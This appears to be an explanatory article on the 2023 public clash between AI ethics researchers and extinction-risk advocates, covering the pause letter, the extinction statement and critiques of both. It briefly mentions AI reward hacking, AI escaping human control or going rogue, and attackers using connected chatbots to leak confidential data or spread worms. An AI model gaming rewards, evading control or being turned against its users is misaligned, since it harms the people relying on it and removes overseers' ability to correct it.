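# The 2023 public clash between AI ethics researchers and extinction-risk warnings

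## The two research communities and what happened in 2023

In the spring of 2023, a public argument broke out between two groups worried about artificial intelligence. One had spent years documenting damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions about loans and bail. The other studied the possibility that far more capable systems could escape human control and, in the worst case, kill everyone. Two open statements put the second worry on front pages between March and May, and many in the first group objected.

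AI ethics researchers study the systems that companies and governments now use, and ask whom those systems harm and who is responsible. Much of the field grew out of a workshop on fairness in machine learning that began in 2014. "People thought it was silly to work on this," one of its founders told Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. In Gender Shades, a typical study from 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from their face was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. Others in the field study surveillance, or the pay of the workers who label training data. Many researchers in the field trace such failures to the institutions around a system as much as to its code, so they favour remedies such as regulation, outside audits and a say for the people affected.

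AI safety researchers work on keeping advanced AI under human control and preventing catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than they are. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, turned this worry into five engineering problems. One is reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Another is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise work they cannot fully check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, has strongly influenced the field. Safety researchers mostly study future harms, which they try to anticipate from the growing capabilities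 of AI systems.

Both communities are loose, and some people belong to both. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Yet 51% of authors with at least two papers had output that touched both fields. This probably overstates the overlap, because the sorting relied on keywords and a single ethics term could make a safety researcher "mixed". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model grade 3,555 papers on how far they engaged with the other field. It classified 95.4% as disengagement and only 32 papers as open confrontation. The two sides mostly ignored each other in their published research, and the fight of 2023 took place in open letters, in newspapers and on Twitter.

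### Language models, ChatGPT and GPT-4

The argument was set off by large language models, which are programs that predict text. Developers feed a model an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it can predict the next piece of text well from what comes before. To write, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The method is old, but developers had not used it at this scale before. According to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), Google's BERT of 2019 had 340 million parameters and learned from 16 gigabytes of text, while OpenAI's GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 570 gigabytes.

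For a couple of years these systems interested mainly researchers, programmers and investors. Then on 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model further trained for conversation, as a free website. Millions of people typed in questions and got fluent answers. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly stronger model, and reported that it scored in about the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam. Seeing such an improvement within months made people wonder what the next model would do.

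### Two departures from Google

By then some of the best-known ethics researchers already had a bitter history with the companies building language models. In September 2020 Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, asked the linguist Emily Bender whether she had written anything about the ethics of such models. Bender had not, so the two wrote a paper with Mitchell, three others from the Google team and one of Bender's graduate students. They ran no new experiments but gathered earlier findings on the energy used in training and on the racist and sexist material in web text. They also likened a language model to a parrot that strings words together without reference to meaning. Google was already using a language model in its search engine.

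In late November, Megan Kacholia, a Google vice-president, told Gebru to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru's and Google's accounts differ on what happened next.

Gebru gave her account in an email to colleagues, published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, and in an interview with MIT Technology Review. She had told the company's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent the draft to more than thirty researchers for comment. Nobody would tell her who had objected to it, and her manager could only read the criticisms to her from a confidential document. She wrote a six-page answer, and Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm the retraction.

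On 1 December Gebru offered to remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and set up a more open process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was ready. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women in the research division, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". The next evening her staff told her that she had supposedly resigned. Gebru maintains that Google fired her, and she blames racism, sexism and censorship.

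Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, gave the company's account in an email to staff, which Platformer also printed. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, though Google requires two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. The reviewers judged that it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone consulted about the paper. Google would not meet them and, in Dean's words, accepted "her decision to resign".

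Both sides agree that Gebru threatened to leave and that Google chose the date. But her departure looks more like a firing than a resignation, because she had only offered to work out a leaving date, and Kacholia's email also gave Gebru's message to the mailing list as a reason for ending her employment at once. Dean's complaint about missing citations doesn't explain much about why Google stopped the paper, since authors normally fix such gaps by revising, and the field's main conference accepted it. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why. By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal.

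Mitchell's firing had less to do with the paper itself. After Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a script to search her own work email, and according to Simonite's sources she was retrieving her notes on incidents of alleged discrimination. Google suspended her access in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. In a statement to Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021), it accused her of taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said the company had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. The parrots paper appeared that March and listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as one of its four authors.

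Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works outside the big companies to study the harms of current systems. Mitchell became chief ethics scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale dangers from technology, issued the first of the two warnings, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It is dated 22 March and reached the newspapers on 29 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, and outside experts were to audit compliance. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, labels to tell synthetic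 material from real, and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

The letter does not use the word "extinction". Its closest passages are questions about losing "control of our civilization" and about nonhuman minds that might "replace us", which appear alongside questions about propaganda and the automation of jobs. The letter also does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Two days after its release, Future of Life Institute staff suggested in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that a limit on the computing power used in a training run could serve as the measure. They added that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. They said they had drafted the letter themselves after consulting experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

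Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on the day of release, and by 5 May there were 27,565. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak drew most of the headlines. The list at first included false names, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, among them. The institute blamed the false names on an early social media leak and tightened its checks.

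The parrots paper is the first work cited in the letter's first footnote. On 31 March its four listed authors published a joint reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.

### The extinction statement

On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. He said he had quit so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and LeCun for work on neural networks. Also in May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then three of the leading AI companies, met President Biden and Vice President Harris. On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation.

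The second warning followed on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a single sentence of 22 words, published in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as "pandemics and nuclear war". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long list of policies would have diluted the message. He wanted a text that people could sign even if they disagreed about which risks were the most serious or what to do about them. The press release also mentioned harms that people were already experiencing and called it crucial to address them.

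More than 350 people signed. Some had signed the March letter too, but the overlap among famous names is smaller than one might expect.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Yes | Yes |
| Andrew Barto, University of Massachusetts | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | No | Yes |
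| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Yann LeCun, Meta | No | No |

The two texts demanded different things, which probably explains much of this pattern. The March letter would have required the laboratories to stop something within weeks, whereas a chief executive could sign the May statement without changing any plan. The split wasn't total, since the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, signed the pause letter, as did three research scientists at DeepMind. Marian Croak, the executive whom Google had put in charge of its responsible-AI teams after Gebru's exit, signed the extinction statement.

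### From June to the Bletchley summit

Essays and counter-statements appeared throughout the summer. Scholars of FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, circulated their own statement on AI harms and policy, which welcomed the growing calls to develop AI in the public interest and pointed to their field's long record of anticipating harm. Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed it, VentureBeat reported. On 27 June, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". On 12 August, *Scientific American* published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Hanna, 2023), an essay by Bender and DAIR's research director, Alex Hanna.

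On 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration together with the European Union. In it, they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and also listed bias and privacy among the problems that needed attention. Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute around the time of the summit.

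## Why ethics researchers rejected the pause letter

Some of the first people to object to the pause letter were researchers whose work it cited. They thought the letter exaggerated what language models could do and left out the damage companies were already doing with them.

### The quarrel over a footnote

The letter opens with the claim that, according to extensive research, "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The Future of Life Institute's footnote to that sentence lists the parrots paper and eleven other works, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Gebru objected on Twitter the day after the letter reached the newspapers. "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper," she wrote, according to Mail & Guardian's *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023).

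In 2021, Bender and colleagues had compared language models to parrots and warned that hype about them misleads both the public and researchers. Many of the harms they described happen when people mistake fluent machine text for the words of someone who can answer for it. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because they believed translation software that had turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. If misplaced trust causes such harms, telling the public that AI competes with human intelligence makes them worse, because it encourages people to trust the output.

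Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, responded in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." But the researchers who wrote the paper rejected that sentence. They agreed that AI poses serious risks to society but denied that it had human-competitive intelligence, so the citation was wrong even by Tegmark's standard.

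Still, "the opposite" overstates how much the two texts differ as a whole. In the paper, Bender and Gebru's team had asked whether ever larger language models were necessary and urged the field to back off from building them. The letter's signatories also wanted developers to step back from a race to ever larger models, but they disagreed with the team about why that race was dangerous.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, also cited in the footnote, objected for a different reason. Her 2022 paper is about existential risk, but it examines how people's present use of AI could affect decisions about climate change or nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. But Hendrycks, another researcher cited in the footnote, who organised the extinction statement two months later, stood by the letter and said it was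 sensible to consider events that look unlikely but would be devastating.

Bender also criticized the letter in a Twitter thread, calling it a "hot mess" and "just dripping with AI hype". In a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *Open letter calling for AI pause shines light on fierce debate*, she wrote that the harms *Stochastic Parrots* described "have never been about 'too powerful AI'". She was worried about the concentration of power in a few people's hands, the use of machines to reproduce oppression, and damage to the information people rely on and to the natural environment. Companies could cause all of these harms with the models they already had, so a cap on the power of new ones would not prevent them.

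In an interview with Reuters, Mitchell criticized the letter for not defining "more powerful than GPT-4." She also said that the drafters had treated questionable ideas as given and so told a story about AI that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added.

### The statement of 31 March

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," made the ethics researchers' fullest case in a joint reply to the letter. According to DAIR's summary, their premise is that the harms of "so-called AI" come from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems.

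Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations and said they had proposed them in 2021. They named one, systems for tracing where media comes from and for watermarking synthetic material, although their 2021 paper had raised watermarking only as a question. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, in a passage that also appears in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They attributed the focus on hypothetical risks to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, and called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm.

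They then listed three ongoing harms that, in their view, the letter did not address at all:

- Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to build products that enrich a handful of firms.
- Synthetic media is spreading rapidly, which reproduces oppression and endangers the information people depend on.
- Power is concentrating in a few hands, which deepens inequality.

"Not at all" is a slight overstatement. The signatories asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, and wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, so they at least touched on synthetic media and concentrated power. The complaint about workers and data is correct, though, because the letter mentions neither. It also doesn't mention discrimination, the subject on which much of the ethics field had built its reputation.

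The four authors wanted responsibility for AI to stay with its builders. They argued that phrases like "powerful digital minds" lead people to imagine a sentient being behind the text, so readers trust the output uncritically and treat the machine as the one that acted. The letter's warning about digital minds that not even their creators can reliably control illustrates the concern, because it makes the creators sound like bystanders. But a company that sells something it cannot control is arguably more to blame for the results than one that sells something it can, and some people signed the letter for roughly that reason.

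The authors wanted companies to be regulated. They argued that the law should make clear to people when they are looking at synthetic media, and should require developers to document and disclose their training data and model designs. They also wanted companies to be responsible for making their tools safe and for what those tools produce. DAIR's summary adds rules against exploitative labour practices. The pause letter contains close parallels to the demands about synthetic media and liability, but not to those about labour or the disclosure of training data.

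The two groups also differed over who should make decisions about AI. The statement agreed with the letter that these decisions should not fall to unelected tech leaders, but it also opposed leaving them to academics with close financial ties to Silicon Valley. It called for the people most affected to have a say, including migrants who face "digital border walls", workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of language models, and artists whose work companies take for profit.

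The pause letter discussed giving society "a chance to adapt" and having institutions to cope with the disruption that AI "will cause". Gebru and her co-authors rejected that premise. They described the race to build larger systems as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", in a passage quoted by PC Gamer. In their view, debating how fast to build larger systems already conceded that everyone had to build them.

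The researchers put another objection in a footnote. The letter's drafters had written that society had paused other technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, and had listed eugenics as an example. The researchers replied that eugenics is a real practice that has done harm since the nineteenth century and continues today. This small point illustrates why they found the letter so grating, since its drafters had treated harm that people had already suffered as a hypothetical risk.

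### A present harm for each speculative one

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made a more practical case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, within days of the letter. They agreed with its signatories that misinformation, safety and the effect on labour were three of the main risks of AI. But they argued that the letter described a speculative version of each problem and left out the version that was already hurting people.

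The signatories had asked about a flood of propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the difficult part had always been distributing false stories, not writing them. Freely available models good enough to write propaganda had existed for some time, but they had seen no prominent campaign that used them. They were more worried about people relying on chatbots for facts, because developers train these models to produce plausible text, whether or not it is true. The technology site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41.

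The signatories asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs". The drafters cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that scores on exams designed for humans are weak evidence of how useful a model is at work. They called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that advertises its target by overstating what it can do. They saw the harm as a shift of power from workers to companies. Firms had built image generators from artists' work without paying or crediting them, and the workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a pause "does nothing to redress the harms of already deployed models", and suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts.

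This last point is hard to answer, since the pause was never meant to cover products already on sale. But it applies only to the pause. The letter also called for new regulators, outside audits and liability, which could all have covered existing products.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the letter's warning about losing control of civilization by pointing to ordinary computer security risks. Users had already got nearly every chatbot to reveal confidential details. As companies connected such models to email and other software, attackers could use them to steal personal data, shut down systems or perhaps release worms that spread from one model to another. None of this required more capable models than those already on sale. Both researchers recognised the need to consider AI's long-term effects, and Narayanan tweeted that the letter's distant worries were "valid long-term concerns",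 according to Techdirt. He objected to people using them to distract from present harm. In their essay, the two wrote that such worries had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources, but they gave no figures.

Narayanan and Kapoor also thought a pause was the wrong tool. Governments can contain nuclear weapons partly because these are expensive and difficult to build. Language models were far cheaper, the knowledge was widespread, and a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model, roughly in the class of GPT-3, already ran on a 2020 laptop. They expected new risks to come mainly from the thousands of applications being built on existing models, so they preferred product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for products such as medical tools and search engines. The laptop example only partly supports their case, because it shows that nobody can recall a model once it is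 released, whereas the signatories wanted to stop training runs larger than GPT-4's, which only a few companies could afford in 2023. Falling costs would be a more serious problem for a long ban than for a six-month halt.

Joanna Bryson, who works on AI and ethics at the Hertie School in Berlin, also preferred ordinary regulation. She told her Twitter followers that AI products need documentation, audits and rules, and that an arbitrary slowdown would provide none of these. She was annoyed that the drafters had not acknowledged the European Union's AI Act, which was then well advanced in the legislature.

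### The replies, and the ethics scholars who signed

In an FAQ published on the same day as the DAIR statement, the Future of Life Institute denied that it was indifferent to present harms. Its staff named discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to labour and the environment, and said they had supported the EU's AI Act, among other measures. They wrote that work on present and future dangers was "not mutually exclusive". This partly answers Bryson, but it does less to answer the DAIR statement, which had criticised what the letter itself emphasised.

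On hype, the staff replied that several leading companies were openly trying to build AI that could match the best humans at almost any task, and that no law of nature ruled it out. They conceded that they might be wrong, but argued that even readers who thought such AI was hype should worry, because existing systems were dangerous in the wrong hands. For example, researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could instead design new biochemical weapons. This argument is much easier to reconcile with the parrots paper than the letter's opening sentence is, because it doesn't depend on AI having anything like human intelligence.

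Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, had signed on similar grounds. He wrote that he was "still a skeptic" who thought the models were shallow and nowhere near human-level intelligence, but that "they can still do real damage". He did not agree with everything in the letter but promoted it because he thought the public needed the conversation. When a Twitter user suggested that the signers were white men unconcerned about current harms, Marcus replied that he had repeatedly called for attention to how existing systems perpetuate past bias.

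Several ethics scholars also signed the letter, including Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol; Raja Chatila, who works on the ethics of robotics and AI in Paris; and Danielle Allen, who directed Harvard's centre for ethics. For an MIT course project, *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers for their reasons. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the signers. Most respondents did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes in parts of the letter, and almost none had much hope that a six-month pause would happen. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders conceded that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

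Winfield's reasons closely resembled those in the DAIR statement. He was angry that technology companies hire content moderators in poorer countries for low pay and give them no psychological support for viewing disturbing material all day. He objected to huge companies getting rich from publicly funded science, and he called releasing systems that nobody understands "just bad engineering". He signed to get regulators' attention. Struckman and Kupiec received too few replies to show how common such views were among the tens of thousands who signed, but they do show that a signature was poor evidence of what someone feared. Winfield and Gebru disagreed less about AI than about whether a letter with this wording was worth supporting.

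At least six people who had signed the pause letter also signed the later FAccT statement, alongside Gebru, Narayanan and Kapoor. They included Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University, who had told Struckman and Kupiec that the pause letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The FAccT statement contains no call for a pause and no mention of human-competitive intelligence.

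## Why ethics researchers rejected the extinction statement

Ethics researchers objected to the extinction statement within hours of its release on 30 May, although it contained little of what they had attacked in the pause letter. It had no footnotes, did not claim that AI rivalled human intelligence and did not call for a moratorium. It did compare the danger of AI to that of pandemics and nuclear war, and some of its signatories were building the systems.

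Journalists tended to treat separate objections as one. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* says in a single sentence that many experts consider the fears both unrealistic and a distraction from biased systems. Critics made at least four other objections. Some of these arguments depend on the danger being imaginary, while others would hold even if it were real.

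### A documented danger and a hypothetical one

Sasha Luccioni, a researcher who leads climate work at Hugging Face, thought the comparison was misleading. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, she called climate change and pandemics "very concrete, current risks" affecting millions of people, and the destruction of humanity by AI "very hypothetical". Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, tweeted that the claim was "BS" and that the world already had global warming and nuclear weapons to worry about, according to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023).

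Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, was one of ten academics who commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. He said there was no evidence of an existential threat, but that a lot of research showed that systems for policing, job interviews and airport surveillance were inaccurate and prejudiced against people of colour, women and disabled people.

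Luccioni made a small mistake, since the signatories had named pandemics and nuclear war, not climate change. Nuclear war is the harder case for her argument because no two nuclear powers have fought one, so the fear of it is also partly a forecast. But nuclear weapons exist, two have destroyed cities, and it is easy to explain how a nuclear war might start. The 22-word statement gave no comparable account of the danger from AI.

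Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at Bath, said that unemployment, misinformation, digital addiction and discrimination would certainly not kill eight billion people, and that anyone who saw a specific path to extinction should explain it. When senators twice asked Altman for his worst case, he had answered only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

The Center for AI Safety did list scenarios on its website, which the BBC summarised. People could turn drug-discovery tools into chemical weapons, misinformation could destabilise society, regimes could use AI for surveillance and censorship, and humans could become helplessly dependent on machines. Only the chemical weapons would kill people directly, and none of the four would obviously cause extinction. Safety researchers had published longer arguments elsewhere, but a reader looking for them on the day of the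 statement would have had reason to share Cristianini's frustration.

Jenna Burrell, research director of the institute Data & Society, thought the problem was more fundamental than missing detail. Burrell (2023) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* that a warning about the future creates urgency but can't be disproved. The same is true of warnings about any unprecedented disaster, though, and human extinction can't have a precedent. This seems to me a reason to demand a good argument rather than to ignore one.

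The signers did not agree on what they had endorsed. Two days after his signature became public, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the sentence as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons as risks worth serious effort, and had paid too little attention to the word "extinction". Yudkowsky, who also signed, told Fast Company in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* that the sentence sounds true whether you think the problem is more or less under control or expect AI to kill everyone by default. Hendrycks had wanted a text that broad, but as a result the 350 signatures showed very little about how likely the signers thought extinction was.

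### Attention and accountability

Bender told Vice that the statement looked like a "media stunt" that made the companies' technology seem far more powerful than it was and drew attention away from the harm they were doing. In a tweet quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Goudarzi, 2023), she compared the "AI bros" to the villains in *Scooby-Doo*, a cartoon in which crooks dress up as monsters to scare people off. She wrote that the mask hid data theft, wasted energy, bias and a polluted supply of information. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. DAIR recirculated its reply to the pause letter the same day.

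Bender and Baker argued that talk of extinction draws the public and regulators away from present harms, and that the companies want this to happen. Critics based the second claim mainly on timing. A week before the statement, Altman had said that OpenAI might "cease operations" in the European Union because of the AI Act, which would have made the company publish summaries of the copyrighted data it trained on. Bender found it unsurprising that companies with a business model based on taking data would want to reframe the discussion. Luccioni also suspected that OpenAI wanted to shift the discussion away from data consent, the legality of the systems and their false output.

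The timing is suggestive, but it can't explain why university professors signed, or why Hinton, who had just left Google, did. None of these critics measured where public attention was going, although other researchers later tried. Hendrycks told the BBC that people shouldn't treat present and future risks as competing concerns, because work on current problems could help address later ones.

Luccioni also tweeted charts showing Google's electricity-related emissions more than doubling between 2020 and 2021, and wondered whether language models such as Bard had contributed. Bard cannot account for the rise, because Google did not release it until 2023. The company was already running other language models in its search engine, but the charts alone don't show how much electricity those used.

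Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, worried most about accountability. She told the Science Media Centre that if people come to believe AI itself is the danger, they will try to hold AI responsible, rather than the organisations that develop it, at a time when governments are drafting the rules. Gebru and Bender had made a similar argument in March.

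Aitken added that AI systems "do what they are programmed to do". That is a poor description of language models, which often surprise their developers, but her argument about accountability doesn't depend on it.

### The signers who could have stopped

Meredith Whittaker, who had left Google in 2019 and now ran the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, doubted that the executives who signed were sincere. She told Fast Company that people would know the statement wasn't just theatre if the signers were to "quit their jobs, unplug the data centers" and act to stop AI development. She compared them to an American president publicly begging someone to issue an executive order. Goudarzi similarly asked why AI's makers would keep releasing something they feared, since AI, unlike a tsunami, is made by people. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to people shouting "hold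 me back!" and called it bluffing, though he told Popular Science that most of the signers meant well.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement, which weakens the usual defence that a laboratory that stopped alone would hand the lead to its rivals. They could at least have said under what conditions they would stop together.

Whittaker's criticism doesn't apply to most of the other signers, who had no data centres to shut down. It also doesn't settle whether the danger is real, since people often keep doing things they sincerely believe are dangerous. She was mainly questioning the executives' sincerity, and the best evidence on that is what their companies lobbied for. Altman had asked the Senate to license AI developers while objecting to European rules. Mark Sullivan, who wrote the Fast Company article, suggested that Altman might prefer laws about distant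 risks, which Congress was unlikely to pass soon, to laws about present risks, which could take effect quickly.

### Harms that fall short of extinction

Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and Mozilla fellow, asked in a tweet that Vice reprinted, "Is extinction status that necessary for something to be important?" She could not understand why people preferred a story about saving the world to helping the next person. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told the Science Media Centre that AI could cause "huge destruction" without threatening the species. She thought people were much more likely to damage democracy by relying on systems that were partly stupid than to be killed by very intelligent ones.

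The Center for AI Safety could fairly reply that it had never called other harms unimportant. Its preamble to the statement mentioned a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks", and its press release called for action on harms that people were already suffering. But the center also wrote in the preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. This must have seemed odd to researchers who had themselves struggled for years to interest chief executives in wrongful arrests.

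Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, suggested that the elite care about extinction because it would kill them too, whereas harms that fall on marginalised people don't attract the same signatures. In tweets collected in HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023), Torres argued that marginalised groups lose either way, because they die if AI kills everyone and go on being ignored if society devotes its resources to preventing a hypothetical catastrophe.

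The second half of this argument depends on the other objections. If the danger is real, marginalised people gain as much as anyone from averting it. They lose only if the danger is negligible or if the money and attention would otherwise have gone to them. Torres assumed the danger was negligible by calling the catastrophe hypothetical, and gave no evidence in the tweets that the money and attention would have gone to marginalised people.

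Torres made a stranger accusation twelve days later, which was that some signers did not mean by "extinction" what the public thought they meant. The argument concerns a group of overlapping movements that Torres and Gebru call TESCREAL, an acronym whose parts include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many people in these movements hope that humans will one day give way to enhanced or digital successors who spread through space. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguished three outcomes:

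- In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out for good.
- In final extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out and leaves no successors.
- In normative extinction, humans leave successors who lack something essential, such as consciousness.

According to Torres, people in these movements ultimately care only about avoiding the last two, and would welcome a future without *Homo sapiens* if the right beings replaced us. Torres conceded that not every signer held such views, but said many of the notable ones did. Torres also wrote that the same community supplied at least 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funding.

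Even if this is right about what those signers hope for, it is not a reason to oppose the statement. In the standard example, which Torres discusses, a badly designed AI kills everyone to make paperclips. That would be both a terminal and a normative extinction, so people who love humanity as it is and people who want digital descendants both have reason to prevent it. They disagree about what should happen if AI goes well, and Torres's essay is much better as a warning about who gets to decide that.

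### Rogue machines and powerful people

The most careful critique, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), appeared on the same day as the statement. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, wrote it with Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, and Narayanan, who had criticised the pause letter two months before. They accepted that the year's advances had perhaps made it more probable that some future AI would "go rogue and wipe out humanity". But they denied that preventing this should be a global priority, a term they reserved for problems that are both very important and urgent.

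The ethics researchers' first reason was that people are the nearer danger. The phrase "risk from AI" suggests a machine acting on its own, but they argued that a reckless or malicious person using AI could do whatever a rogue machine might do, and much sooner. This argument is persuasive for most disasters but less so for extinction, because very few people want to kill everyone, themselves included, and safety researchers worry about systems with goals that no person chose.

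Lazar and his co-authors also thought that focusing on rogue machines could make the danger from people worse. In the past, they wrote, the greatest risks had come from people who used technology to gain wealth and power. They thought the executives who had signed the statement were in the best position to do this, and that the rules those executives proposed for future AI would strengthen that position. They distrusted anyone who wanted to sell AI and also be in charge of protecting people from it.

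The three authors then asked the signers how soon they expected the catastrophe. They argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the executives should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to national governments. But they believed most signers thought runaway AI was some way off and needed a scientific advance nobody could foresee. In that case, they said, more urgent harms should come first, because AI was already hurting particular groups of people and was sure to deepen inequality and help governments and companies restrict freedom.

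However, a distant problem can still need early work. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, agreed that human-level AI was not imminent but told the Science Media Centre that the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now", because international agreements take years. The case for dealing with other things first also depends on a forecast of when such systems will arrive, and it is weaker the sooner they do.

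Lazar and colleagues still wanted governments to consider extreme risks. They wanted institutions that could reduce present harms and respond to new dangers as researchers learned more, and they supported precautions against risks that had not yet appeared. They also thought the public should decide whether to build godlike AI at all, and doubted that a majority anywhere supported it.

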